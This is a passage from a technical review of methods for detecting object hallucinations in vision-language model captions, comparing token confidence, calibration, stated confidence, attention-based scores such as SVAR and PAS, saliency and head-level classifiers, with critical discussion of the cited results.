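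This does not show that confidence is usually misleading. In a related analysis of 100 photographs, Zhao and colleagues scored 9,397 words, of which 115 were hallucinated. That is 94 words per photograph, about the length of a whole caption, so they seem to have scored every word, not just object names. If the smaller test also scored every word, the detectors had to separate hallucinated objects from words such as "the" and "with", which is a different task from separating them from real objects.

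It would also have had only about 58 hallucinated words, which gives a standard error of at least 0.03. The results for entropy and confidence are probably too far below 0.5 to be explained by chance alone, but words from the same caption aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Whether an AUROC is above or below 0.5 also depends on which end of the scale counts as risky. Reversing the scale would give 0.620 and 0.599 on the same data, which is close to what other teams found.

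Zhao and colleagues attribute their score's modest AUROC to the rarity of hallucinated labels, which make up about 1.2% of words. Rarity makes an AUROC noisier, but it doesn't by itself pull it towards 0.5. The mix of words is a more likely reason, because a word like "the" is correct whether or not it depends on the image, so a low contrast score on it counts as a mistake by the detector.

### What can calibration repair?

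A score is calibrated if it matches how often the claims it scores are true. For example, 80% of mentions with a calibrated score of 0.8 are of objects that are in the picture. A token probability may be well calibrated for predicting the next word of a caption but badly calibrated for whether the object is in the picture, as the chair examples show.

The usual remedy is to collect labelled mentions and fit a curve that converts the raw score into an observed frequency. If objects with a token probability of 0.60 are present 85% of the time, the curve turns 0.60 into 0.85. People can then interpret the number and choose a threshold based on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm.

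But the curve can't make the detector better at distinguishing real objects from hallucinated ones. If $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(a) > f(b)$ exactly when $a > b$. AUROC depends only on which mention in each pair has the higher risk, so the curve doesn't change it. A hallucinated chair and a real lamp that both start with 0.60 both end with 0.85. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.72, even a mention that scores riskier than 90% of the real objects has only a 34% chance of being hallucinated. With good calibration, its score would correctly be 34%, but most mentions with that score would still be real.

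Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, so a word's new probability also depends on its competitors. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.50 and its only rival has the other 0.50, while in a separate prediction a word has 0.40 and sixty rivals have 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the first word stays at 0.50 and the second rises to 0.96, so their order changes. The AUROC may therefore go up or down, but the method uses only information that was already in the output distribution.

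Fitting a separate curve for each object category can also change the ranking, because it adds information about which words are often hallucinated. This may well improve the AUROC, but the improvement comes from information about the word rather than the image.

### Confidence without the evidence

Calibration can also break down when the input changes. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), researchers gave a VLM questions about photographs but replaced each photograph with a detailed text description. The model became severely overconfident. When they added an image generated from the same description, accuracy and calibration recovered substantially.

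The generated picture can't contain more information about the original photograph than the description it was made from. So the recovery suggests calibration depends partly on whether the model gets an image at all, not only on how much it can learn from the input. A curve fitted on ordinary photographs may therefore be misleading when an image is missing.

With medical images, a model's confidence can rise when the image is blank or missing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 with the real image to 95 with a blank image or none, while its confidence in the correct answer fell to 10 or less. InternVL's confidence also rose, from 18.5 to 57.6, with an uninformative image. This may be because a real mammogram supports several answers to some degree, whereas without it the model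 falls back on a single default answer with little competition.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested a milder change, blurring only the part of the picture that a question was about. For six VLMs on three benchmarks, the blur left the next-token distribution almost unchanged on 40% to 97% of the samples. On 83 such samples, a simple classifier used the image encoder's output to distinguish blurred pictures from unblurred ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. Yet the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of these samples.

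Zhang concludes that the information is in the encoder but doesn't reach the output. That may be right, though the classifier only had to detect blur. A person can notice that a chair is blurred and still recognise it as a chair, and in that case an unchanged answer is reasonable.

The wrong answers are harder to explain in this way. Zhang shows six samples that three models all got wrong with confidence above 0.99, and on which the blur had almost no effect. The errors included denying objects that were plainly visible. A detector based on confidence would rank these answers among the most reliable. The six samples were hand-picked, but on the HallusionBench benchmark, typically 25% to 30% of the samples least sensitive to the blur were both wrong and more confident than the median.

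### Asking whether the object is there

After the model has written a caption, one can ask it "Is there a chair in the image?" This avoids several problems with the probability of the word "chair" in the caption. "Yes" and "no" don't compete for probability with "seat" or "lamp", and if one asks the question without the caption, the model can't infer the chair from the earlier text.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried this with yes-or-no questions about objects, in the style of the POPE benchmark. They used 2,495 mentions of hallucinated objects and 2,495 mentions of present objects from captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, and repeated the random selection of present mentions 1,000 times. The model's answers were right 67.77% of the time, compared with 78.67% for VisER, their detector based on hidden states and word vectors. The questions also took longer, at 3.19 seconds compared with 2.36 for VisER.

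They also report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the hallucinated objects. Because the two classes are the same size, accuracy and F1 are enough to work out how often each method was right about each class.

| Method | Hallucinated objects it caught | Present objects it wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 39% | 3% |
| VisER | 82% | 25% |

When asked directly, LLaVA confirmed about 61% of its own hallucinations. But it rarely rejected an object that was there, which matters because most mentions in real captions are correct. If 22% of mentions are hallucinated, as is typical for this model, then at these rates asking LLaVA directly would give the right answer about 84% of the time, and VisER would be right about 77% of the time. Calling every object present would be right 78% of the time, so accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector when one class is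 much larger than the other.

Much of the gap in the balanced test may come from the choice of threshold. A plain yes or no fixes the threshold, but one could instead record the probability of "yes" and accept the object only if it is at least, say, 0.95. Assuming normal distributions, as before, the rates in the table correspond to AUROCs of about 86 for the question and 87 for VisER. These rough estimates suggest that the question may be nearly as informative as VisER, but that its yes-or-no threshold accepts too many objects.

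Asking a model whether an object is present removes the influence of the caption but keeps the rest of the scene, so the answer doesn't show whether the model used the object itself. Lan and colleagues found that models usually still answered yes when the object's pixels were blacked out.

### Asking how sure the model is

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. The model generates this statement as text, like the rest of its answer, so the stated confidence need not match the model's internal probabilities.

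*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) covers 3,800 predictions from two small models on photographs with six kinds of degradation. Qwen2-VL-2B always stated the same confidence, so its stated confidence detected errors no better than chance, and SmolVLM usually stated none. Token probabilities from the same predictions detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99. On severely underexposed photographs, however, accuracy collapsed while stated confidence and token probabilities barely changed.

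Larger models do produce varied confidence scores, but these often have little connection with the reasoning that comes before them. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B first describes the image, then reasons about it, and finally scores its confidence in each step from 0 to 10. When the researchers varied parts of this written reasoning, the distribution of the visual confidence score stayed almost the same in about 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% for a version trained for calibration. Training can therefore make stated confidence match average accuracy better without making it depend more on what the model wrote about the image.

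### Comparing several captions

Measuring agreement across samples is another way to handle competing words. The model describes the same photograph ten times with random sampling, and the detector counts how many descriptions mention a chair. If the detector treats "seat" and "chair" as the same object, synonyms no longer split the score. The count estimates how likely the model is to mention a chair anywhere in its description.

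Agreement across sampled captions is a closer measure of an object's presence than the probability of a single token, but it still measures what the model tends to write. If the model adds a computer mouse to nearly every picture of a keyboard, the mouse will appear in nearly every sample, whether or not it is there. A small real object that the model mentions in only two of ten captions will look doubtful. Agreement should therefore work best on errors from chance word choices and worst on errors from strong expectations about the scene. Ten captions also take about ten times as much computation as one, and Chen and colleagues left sampling methods out of their comparison because these methods need several runs of the model.

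### Where confidence works well

Token probabilities take little compute to obtain and require no access to the model's internals. They also depend on the image and can add to the information from other detectors, as a later section describes, although they work poorly as a trigger for automatic correction.

For question answering, a model's answer probabilities can be the best signal of a wrong answer. Zhang compared ways of detecting wrong answers for six models on three benchmarks, 18 combinations in all. The probability of the top answer was the best signal in 10 of them, a combination of several scores was best in seven, and sensitivity to blurring alone was best in only one.

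For LLaVA-NeXT on the POPE questions, the probability of the top answer reached an AUROC of 0.85. On object mentions in captions, a LLaVA-NeXT model scored only 0.58 to 0.59 in the study by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies looked for different errors and may have used different versions of the model. But a gap in this direction is to be expected. In a POPE question, the token is itself the answer to whether the object is there, while in a caption the object's name shares the probability with everything else the model could write next.

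## Does attention to the image show that a mention is grounded?

Information from the image can reach a word only through attention, so attention is a natural place to look for what token probabilities can't reveal. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) states the intuition that the word "cat" should give high attention to the image tokens that cover the cat. This combines two predictions. A word for an object in the image should give the image more total attention than a word for an absent object, and most of that attention should go to the object.

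### Adding up the attention to the image

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the first prediction. For an object word $y_k$, they take one attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and add up its weights on all $n$ image tokens. They call this the visual attention ratio:

$$\mathrm{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_k^{(\ell,h)}(i)$$

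SVAR, the summed visual attention ratio, averages this over the $H$ heads in each layer and adds up the averages for layers 5 to 18:

$$\mathrm{SVAR}(y_k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_k)$$

Jiang and colleagues chose the layers from case studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention from words for real objects to the image was high throughout layers 5 to 26. The researchers used the logit lens to see which words the image tokens decoded to at each layer. These words matched the patches in layers 19 to 26, but mostly didn't in layers 5 to 18. They concluded that the model collects visual information in layers 5 to 18 and interprets it in layers 19 to 26. In an example caption, attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 was higher for the real "bus" and "car" than for the hallucinated "people" and "fire hydrant". The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries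 between these stages are somewhat subjective, and they set different ones for other models.

On captions of 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, the average SVAR was 1.70 for 4,397 mentions of present objects and 1.25 for 1,842 mentions of hallucinated ones. Averaged over the 14 layers, the image received about 12% of the attention from mentions of present objects and 9% from mentions of hallucinated ones. With so many mentions, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap heavily. The AUROC was 74, so if we paired a random mention of a present object with one of a hallucinated object, the hallucinated one would have the higher SVAR about a quarter of the time. Other teams have reported AUROCs of up to 85 for SVAR on the same model.

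The gap varies by model. In MiniGPT-4, the image received about 19% of the attention for mentions of present objects and 14% for mentions of hallucinated ones. In Shikra, the figures were 53% and 49%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SVAR works less well on Shikra because the image gets so much attention in nearly every layer that differences are harder to detect.

Averaging over heads also discards information. When the researchers trained a small neural network on the separate totals for each head in layers 5 to 18, the AUROC rose to 90.2. The same method reached 89.6 with layers 0 to 4, 87.3 with layers 19 to 26, and 84.3 with the last five layers. So the middle layers are hardly better than the earliest ones once a classifier can learn from individual heads. This is hard to explain if the signal comes from the model collecting evidence about the object in the middle layers.

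### Attention to the text so far

A model might also attend more to the generated prefix when it hallucinates a mention. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called the prelim attention score (PAS); "prelim" is their name for the prefix. A higher score means a higher risk of hallucination.

Their motive comes from information theory. If the model predicts a word mainly from the text, adding the photograph should make little difference to the prediction. Writing $Y$ for the next token, they measure the difference as the drop in entropy:

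$$H(Y \mid \text{prompt, prefix}) - H(Y \mid \text{image, prompt, prefix})$$

If the entropy is 2.5 nats without the photograph and 1.0 with it, the photograph reduces uncertainty by 1.5 nats. The average reduction over all photographs is the mutual information between the image and the next token, given the text. To calculate the entropy without the photograph, the researchers estimate the model's prediction using substitute images, as described earlier.

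PAS avoids the extra runs by using attention instead. It adds up the word's attention to the prefix in layer 0, the first layer of the language model, and averages over heads:

$$\mathrm{PAS}(y_k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{prefix}} A^{(0,h)}(k,j)$$

PAS had an average AUROC of 85.0 over three models and two datasets, compared with 74.5 for the entropy drop. Two other ways of comparing the predictions with and without the photograph did better than the entropy drop. The divergence between the two distributions averaged 80.2, and the change in the object word's logit averaged 82.2. SVAR averaged 80.3, but nearly all of the gap between SVAR and PAS comes from Shikra. Without Shikra, PAS averages 85.1 and SVAR averages 84.2.

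Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that PAS beats the direct comparisons because the substitute images give only a noisy estimate of the text-only prediction. That may be part of the reason, but PAS doesn't measure the same quantity as those comparisons. The model can attend heavily to the prefix when generating a word that still depends on the photograph, because earlier words such as "cup" also carry visual information. PAS may also do well because it is related to something else that predicts hallucination.

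Their own comparison of different kinds of attention makes this more likely. Each row of the table gives AUROCs on MSCOCO for a detector that uses only the attention from the object word to one part of the input.

| Attention to | LLaVA-1.5-7B, all layers | LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 0 | MiniGPT-4, layer 0 | Shikra, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 83.7 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Prompt | 79.7 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
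| Image | 75.0 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Start token | 74.0 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

In layer 0, attention to the start token works almost as well as attention to the prefix, and attention to the prompt works just as well, although the start token and the prompt are the same for every photograph. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues point out that attention weights have to sum to one, so the four totals are correlated. This also means that the good results in layer 0 are not specific to the prefix. The length of the prefix could affect all four totals, which a later section examines.

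Layer 0 is also an odd place to look for evidence of how the model used the photograph. No information has moved between positions yet, so the query comes from a single token and contains nothing about the image. The photograph can affect these attention weights only through the keys of the image tokens.

### Compact and scattered attention

SVAR and PAS measure how much attention goes to each part of the input, but not where in the image it falls. In *Beyond the Global Scores*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that weak attention to many unrelated patches can add up to a high total, so SVAR may misclassify a hallucinated object as real. They propose the attention dispersion score, which is low when attention is concentrated in compact regions.

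For each layer, they average the attention map over heads and select the 10% of patches with the most attention. They group neighbouring patches together, counting diagonal neighbours, and discard very small groups, which are likely to be attention sinks. The attention in the remaining groups adds up to $m$. They then calculate the entropy of the attention over the other 90% of patches and divide it by its maximum for the whole grid, which gives a number $\hat H$ between 0 and 1. The score is

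$$\mathrm{ADS} = (1 - m)\,\hat H$$

In an invented example, two words each give 0.20 of their attention to a grid of 100 image patches. The first word gives 0.15 to ten neighbouring patches that cover a cup and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over the remaining 90. The second gives 0.05 to ten isolated patches and spreads the other 0.15 evenly over the rest. SVAR is the same for both words because their totals are equal. However, $m$ is 0.15 in the first map and 0 in the second, where the isolated patches are too small to count as regions. The background is even in both maps, so $\hat H$ is $\ln 90/\ln 100$, or 0.98. The scores are 0.83 for the compact map and 0.98 for the scattered one.

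The difference is modest because most of the attention went to text. If we first rescaled each map so that its attention to the image summed to 1, the scores would be 0.24 and 0.98. The published formula doesn't include this step, so the score depends partly on how much attention the image receives. For example, doubling every weight in the compact map would lower its score from 0.83 to 0.68 without changing the map's shape.

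Attention can be scattered even when a mention is grounded, as when "chairs" refers to several chairs around a room. An object that covers only one patch may also be lost when the method removes small groups. But attention may be compact when the model has mistaken one object for another, such as a leather motorcycle seat for a handbag.

#### A companion measure based on content

Nguyen and colleagues pair the dispersion score with cross-modal grounding consistency, which compares the word's hidden state $h_t$ with the hidden state $v_p$ of each image patch in the same layer. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the measure averages it over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ best-matching patches, by default the top 5%:

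$$\mathrm{CGC} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{T}} \cos(h_t, v_p)$$

This measure doesn't use attention weights. Most of a word's attention can go to one compact region even if the word matches the patches there poorly, and then the two measures give different results.

The researchers calculated both measures in every layer for descriptions of 4,000 MSCOCO photographs, and trained classifiers on 90% of the data. They labelled mentions with GPT-4o because they found that CHAIR often missed objects or flagged too many. They gave GPT-4o the photograph, several human captions and the list of annotated objects, and asked it to find objects that the description mentioned but that appeared in neither the captions nor the list. This method covers more than CHAIR's 80 categories, but it would count a plainly visible mirror as hallucinated if the captions and the list both left it out.

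The best classifier using both measures reached an AUROC of 88 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 94 on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5. It is unclear how much the shape of the attention contributes to this, because the results differ between the paper's experiments.

| Input to the classifier | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR, main comparison | 75 | 68 | 87 |
| SVAR, experiment on combining detectors | 85 | 88 | 86 |
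| Dispersion alone | 86 | 93 | 90 |
| Consistency alone | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| Dispersion and consistency, main comparison | 88 | 94 | 94 |
| Dispersion and consistency, ablation | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| SVAR, dispersion and consistency | 89 | 90 | 90 |

Dispersion beats SVAR by 1 or 11 points on LLaVA and by 5 or 25 on Qwen, depending on which SVAR result we use. The two new measures also seem to do worse with SVAR added than they did without it in the ablation, probably because the experiments used different classifiers or settings. Comparisons within the combining experiment are more reliable, and there the new measures added 2 to 4 points to SVAR. The shape of the attention and its match with the image therefore seem to add some information, but much less than the main comparison suggests.

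The early layers may again be important. Dispersion scores from all layers gave an AUROC of 86 on LLaVA, while scores from a single range of layers gave 72 for layers 6 to 12 and less for every later range. None of these ranges included the first five layers. Combining many layers probably explains some of the improvement, but the first five could explain some too, since they did so well in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

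### What attention weights leave out

Attention sinks among the image tokens can distort all of these scores. Attention weights sum to one, so a sink in the image can gain weight when no other image token matches the word. The total attention to the image may then stay high even though the model detected no evidence for the word there. A sink that took the same share of attention from every word would do little harm to SVAR, because it would raise every total equally.

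A token with a large weight may also contribute very little if its value vector is small. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.30 to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.05 to the tokens covering a cup, whose value vector has length 2. The sink gets six times as much attention, but its contribution has length 0.03, while the cup's has length 0.10, over three times as much.

A large contribution from the patches over the cup may not be information about the cup. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how visual information spreads between tokens through the layers and can move from image tokens into text tokens. In LLaVA, the image comes before the user's request, so an image token can't receive information from the request, but it can receive information from earlier patches. By the middle layers, the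 token at the cup's position may therefore contain information about other parts of the picture.

The amount of attention may not differ between real and hallucinated objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Attention, Different Truths* that both receive equally strong visual attention in the middle-to-late layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They extend the analysis to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B in the supplement.

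This finding and the SVAR result can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because SVAR uses layers 5 to 18 and the totals may converge later. Even where the totals are the same, individual heads can differ. Some may attend more to the image when the object is real, while others attend less (see the next section). Such differences would explain how Jiang and colleagues' classifier reached 87.3 with only layers 19 to 26. Wang and colleagues conclude that what the model attends to matters more than how much. They check the content of the attended regions with the logit lens, a method covered in a later section.

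### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Another response is to estimate how much each attention weight affects the output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, compared attention maps from Qwen2-VL-7B for "wallpaper", which was correct, and "blue", which was hallucinated. The two maps looked much the same. The researchers then multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how much the model's loss on the word changes when the weight changes slightly:

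$$S = \left| A \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} \right|$$

Here $\odot$ means each weight is multiplied by its own gradient. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.04, which is roughly how much the loss would change if the weight dropped to zero. If the gradient were zero, the same weight would have no saliency, however prominent it looked on an attention map. The method averages over heads and then rescales the values in each layer.

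Saliency separated correct from hallucinated words much better, but Zhang and colleagues measured it for earlier output words, not for the image. Across about 12,000 human-labeled tokens, the saliency of the immediately preceding output token averaged 0.47 for correct tokens and 0.19 for hallucinated ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.66 and 0.36 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and 0.51 and 0.22 in InternVL-7B. The researchers conclude that models hallucinate when their earlier output has too little influence on the next token.

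This points in the opposite direction to PAS, which treats high attention to earlier words as a sign of hallucination. Both scores may be valid for what they measure. PAS sums first-layer attention to the whole prefix for object names, while these saliency figures cover all kinds of words and only the token just before each one. But together they show that "relying on the text" is too vague to be a warning sign. Because the method rescales saliency within each layer, a low value for earlier words could also mean that the image had more influence.

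Some of the saliency results are hard to reconcile. Among tokens with a saliency of 0.9 or more, 18% to 28% were hallucinated, depending on the model. In LLaVA, however, 0.9 is about eight standard deviations above the average for hallucinated tokens, so hardly any of them should score that high. Zhang and colleagues also show a hallucinated object with high saliency, in a photograph of a traffic cone, and attribute such cases to confident mistakes, which token probabilities also miss.

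To test whether low saliency causes hallucinations, the researchers weakened the saliency of correct tokens in LLaVA. Reducing it to a fifth raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 35.6% to 56.0%. The model evidently needs its earlier words to write accurate captions, but damaging any important input would probably have a similar effect.

Calculating saliency for the image tokens that cover an object would come closer to measuring whether the word depends on that object. But it would only estimate the effect of a small change in attention, whereas masking the object in the photograph changes the image the model receives.

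## What changes inside the model when the evidence for an object is removed?

In their masking experiment on 180 mentions, with sham masks as a control, Yang and colleagues also measured how each attention head responds to the missing evidence. They chose heads on one part of the data and measured the responses on another, which reduces the risk of picking heads that changed by chance.

The caption is fixed, so the model receives the word "toothbrush" in both versions, even if it would not have written the word with the toothbrush hidden. The experiment therefore shows how the model processes the word when the visual evidence for it is removed, but not whether the model would still choose it. Yang and colleagues found that attention heads respond in different directions, and named the pattern of attention to the image and the start token across all heads the Intrinsic Grounding Signature.

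### Two heads with opposite responses

The researchers call head 16 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B (L31H16) a visual-grounding head. When the mask covered the object, the head's total attention to the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206, while its attention to the start token, an attention sink, rose from 0.488 to 0.534. The sink therefore gained about four fifths of what the image lost.

When the evidence for the object was removed, attention to the image stayed the same in head L15H26, but attention to the sink fell by 0.127. Most of that attention moved to the object word itself (0.103), and some moved to recent text (0.019). The researchers call L15H26 a linguistic-continuation head. They think the model relies on the surrounding language when visual evidence for the word is missing, so it can continue fluently.

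The numbers fit this account, but they also fit others. For example, L15H26 might attend more to a word because the word no longer matches the picture, and this extra attention might even make the model less likely to repeat the error.

### Why the sink can gain or lose attention

The same mask can raise sink attention in one head and lower it in another, as a short derivation shows. For one head, let $z_j$ be the pre-softmax score of the object word's query against the key at position $j$, and let $s$ be the sink's position. The sink's weight is then $\alpha_{o,s} = e^{z_s}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

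Write $Z = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ for the log normaliser, which grows when any position matches the query better. Taking logarithms gives $\log \alpha_{o,s} = z_s - Z$. If $\Delta$ is the value with the object mask minus the value with the sham mask, then

$$\Delta \log \alpha_{o,s} = \Delta z_s - \Delta Z$$

Sink attention can rise because the sink's score rises or because the other positions' scores fall. The start token comes before the image, so the mask can't change its key, and its score can change only through the query.

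Suppose the values of $e^{z_j}$ are 5 for the sink, 3 for the image and 2 for the text. The sink's weight is 5/10, or 0.50. If the mask cuts the image's value to 1, the sink's weight becomes 5/8, or 0.625, although its own score hasn't changed. The logarithm of the weight rises by 0.22, entirely because $Z$ falls. Yang and colleagues explain L31H16 in this way.

Suppose the image stays at 3, but a change in the query lowers the sink to 4 and raises the text to 3. The total is still 10, so $Z$ doesn't change. The sink's weight falls to 0.40 because its score fell, and the image's weight stays at 0.30. L15H26 resembles this case.

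The average attention weights in L31H16 are consistent with the first explanation. Relative to the sink, the weight on the image fell by 29%, while the weight on all the text fell by only about 4%, as we would expect if the mask mainly weakened the match between the word and the image.

However, the identity is true of every attention head, so it can't confirm the explanation by itself. The weights don't determine the identity's two terms either, because adding the same amount to every score changes $z_s$ and $Z$ but not the weights. Separating the terms requires the scores themselves, and Yang and colleagues report that the start token's score changed little where its attention rose.

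### What averaging over heads discards

Yang and colleagues also compared more than 4,000 mentions of hallucinated objects and objects present in the image, all from ordinary captions. Attention to the sink was higher for hallucinated mentions in 455 of the 1,024 heads and lower in the other 569.

Averaging across heads can hide changes that go in opposite directions. Suppose head A gives the sink 0.49 of its attention for a present object and 0.54 for a hallucinated one, while head B gives it 0.40 and 0.35. The average is 0.445 in both cases, but A minus B is 0.09 for the present object and 0.19 for the hallucinated one, which distinguishes them.

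Averaged over all 1,024 heads, sink attention had an AUROC of 0.504, no better than chance. The split of 455 heads to 569 is weak evidence that heads have real opposing effects, because they would also split roughly in half if sink attention were unrelated to hallucination. A weighted combination of heads can predict the labels of mentions from other images, which is stronger evidence.

Averaging over heads weakens the image attention signal less. The average over all heads was about 1.4 standard deviations lower for hallucinated mentions and had an AUROC of 0.811, almost as high as the best single head's 0.826.

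### The trained readout

To combine the heads, Yang and colleagues use logistic regression. For each mention they collect a vector $\phi(o)$ with 2,051 numbers, consisting of 1,024 totals of attention to the image, 1,024 weights on the sink, and the entropy, top-two margin and log probability of the output. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and converts the result into a risk between 0 and 1:

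$$r(o) = \sigma(w^\top \phi(o) + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In the example with two heads, weights of 20 on A and −20 on B with a constant of −2.8 would give the present object a risk of 0.27 and the hallucinated one a risk of 0.73.

The classifier learns to predict CHAIR labels with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so many of the heads have no effect on the prediction. The more common L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero. The table compares the full readout with simpler scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

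| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average sink attention | 0.504 |
| Combination of heads without signs | 0.792 |
| Average image attention | 0.811 |
| Best single head | 0.826 |
| Best single layer | 0.897 |
| Confidence and sink attention, L2 penalty | 0.887 |
| Confidence, sink and image attention, L2 penalty | 0.892 |
| Same inputs, L1 penalty | 0.935 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to keeping the signs of the heads' responses, but their ablation suggests that ignoring many of the inputs also helps. Changing the penalty in the logistic regression raised the AUROC from 0.892 to 0.935, even though both versions allow positive and negative weights. With 2,051 inputs and only a few thousand labelled mentions, a classifier can easily fit noise, and using fewer inputs probably helps to prevent this.

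The comparison between the averages and the readout is also uneven. Like average attention or token probability, the readout gives a single number, but it has weights learned from labelled examples and the averages don't. The labels come from CHAIR, which checks only whether a mentioned object is in the image, so lucky guesses count as safe in training, despite the name "grounding signature".

The risk can't be read directly as a probability of hallucination, because training gives hallucinated and present mentions equal total weight even though present objects are more common. If a fifth of mentions are hallucinated, a risk of 0.5 from an otherwise well-calibrated classifier means about a 20% chance of hallucination. This difference doesn't affect the AUROC, but it matters when choosing a threshold, including the one for the paper's correction method, which rewrites high-risk mentions.

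Yang and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each of six configurations from the LLaVA, Qwen, InstructBLIP and Shikra families, and the AUROC ranged from 0.927 to 0.939. The results show that attention contains similar amounts of information about an object's presence in these models. Because each model had its own classifier, they don't show that the same heads or weights work in all of them. A later section discusses whether some of this information is about the word's position in the caption instead.

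Even within LLaVA, the weight the classifier gives a head is an imperfect guide to that head's role. The weights for L31H16 and L15H26 kept the expected sign in four of five training splits. Many heads contain overlapping information, so the classifier can shift weight between them without predicting much worse.

### Is it the sign or the head that matters?

Averaging over heads removes information about which heads changed and in which direction. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, tested the two separately. For each head, they recorded how attention was divided between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. They expressed each share as the number of standard deviations from that head's average for correct words. A linear classifier then predicted CHAIR labels from these values.

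| Input to the classifier | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All deviations, with signs | 0.913 | 0.904 |
| Sizes of the deviations only | 0.893 | 0.854 |
| Signed deviations, with heads shuffled for each mention | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| One number for the overall size | 0.555 | 0.675 |

On captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs, removing the signs reduced performance by 2 points for LLaVA and 5 for Qwen, while shuffling the heads reduced it by 12 and 16. On yes-or-no questions from POPE, removing the signs slightly improved the results. Which heads behave unusually therefore seems to matter more than the direction in which they deviate, although direction helps with captions.

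In a larger comparison, Wang and colleagues also found that averaging the heads within each layer loses information. On MSCOCO captions from six models, a linear classifier's AUROC was 7 to 14 points higher when it received each head separately instead of layer averages. Subtracting each head's usual behaviour and rescaling the result then made little further difference, because the classifier can learn to do both.

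This supports Yang and colleagues' basic finding that averaging attention hides information, but it weakens their claim that opposite signs are the main reason. In Wang and colleagues' detector, image attention alone, kept separate for each head, reached an AUROC of 91.9 on LLaVA, compared with 93.1 for all four sources. The opposing changes in sink attention may therefore add little to each head's total image attention.

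### Do these heads cause hallucinations?

Masking the object changes only the image, so it shows that missing evidence changes the heads' attention. To show that the heads cause hallucinations, researchers would have to change the heads, run the model on the same image and check whether it writes a different word.

Timing also limits the causal claim. The signature uses attention from the object word's own position, which the model computes only after choosing the word. If "chair" is a single token, attention at that position can't have caused the model to choose it, though it could affect later words. If the name spans several tokens, it could also affect the remaining pieces. The same heads may have behaved similarly one step earlier, when the model was choosing the word, but that needs a separate test.

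Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for Role-Break. The unusual behaviour they measure could cause a hallucination, result from it or partly counteract it, and they did not intervene on the heads to find out which.

#### Replacing the object's image tokens

Several studies change the model's internal state, sometimes by replacing only the image tokens that cover an object. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced these tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with a token averaged over many other images, using a set of 4,318 simple photographs. When they replaced the object's tokens, about 13 on average, LLaVA stopped naming the object in 33% of the descriptions that had named it. When they also replaced the neighbouring tokens, about 33 in total, it stopped in 72%. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 15% and 51%.

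The neighbours may matter because the image encoder has already spread information between patches, or because the object's patches don't cover its edges exactly. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to list the objects in a photograph and checked whether it named a particular one. Its success rate fell from 58% to 19% when they replaced the 8% of image tokens that overlapped the object, but only to 57% when, as a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

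Neo and colleagues covered each object with noise, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced it with a plausible background. Both teams kept only photographs where the model recognised the object before the change but not after it. This excludes most lucky guesses, so the results show where the evidence is located when the model relies on it, but not how often it does. The filter may also explain why these effects look larger than those Lan and colleagues found with blacked-out photographs, where models usually still answered yes.

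If a fifth of the 180 mentions in the masking experiment were lucky guesses that didn't respond to the mask, the average response of the rest would be a quarter larger than the reported figures.

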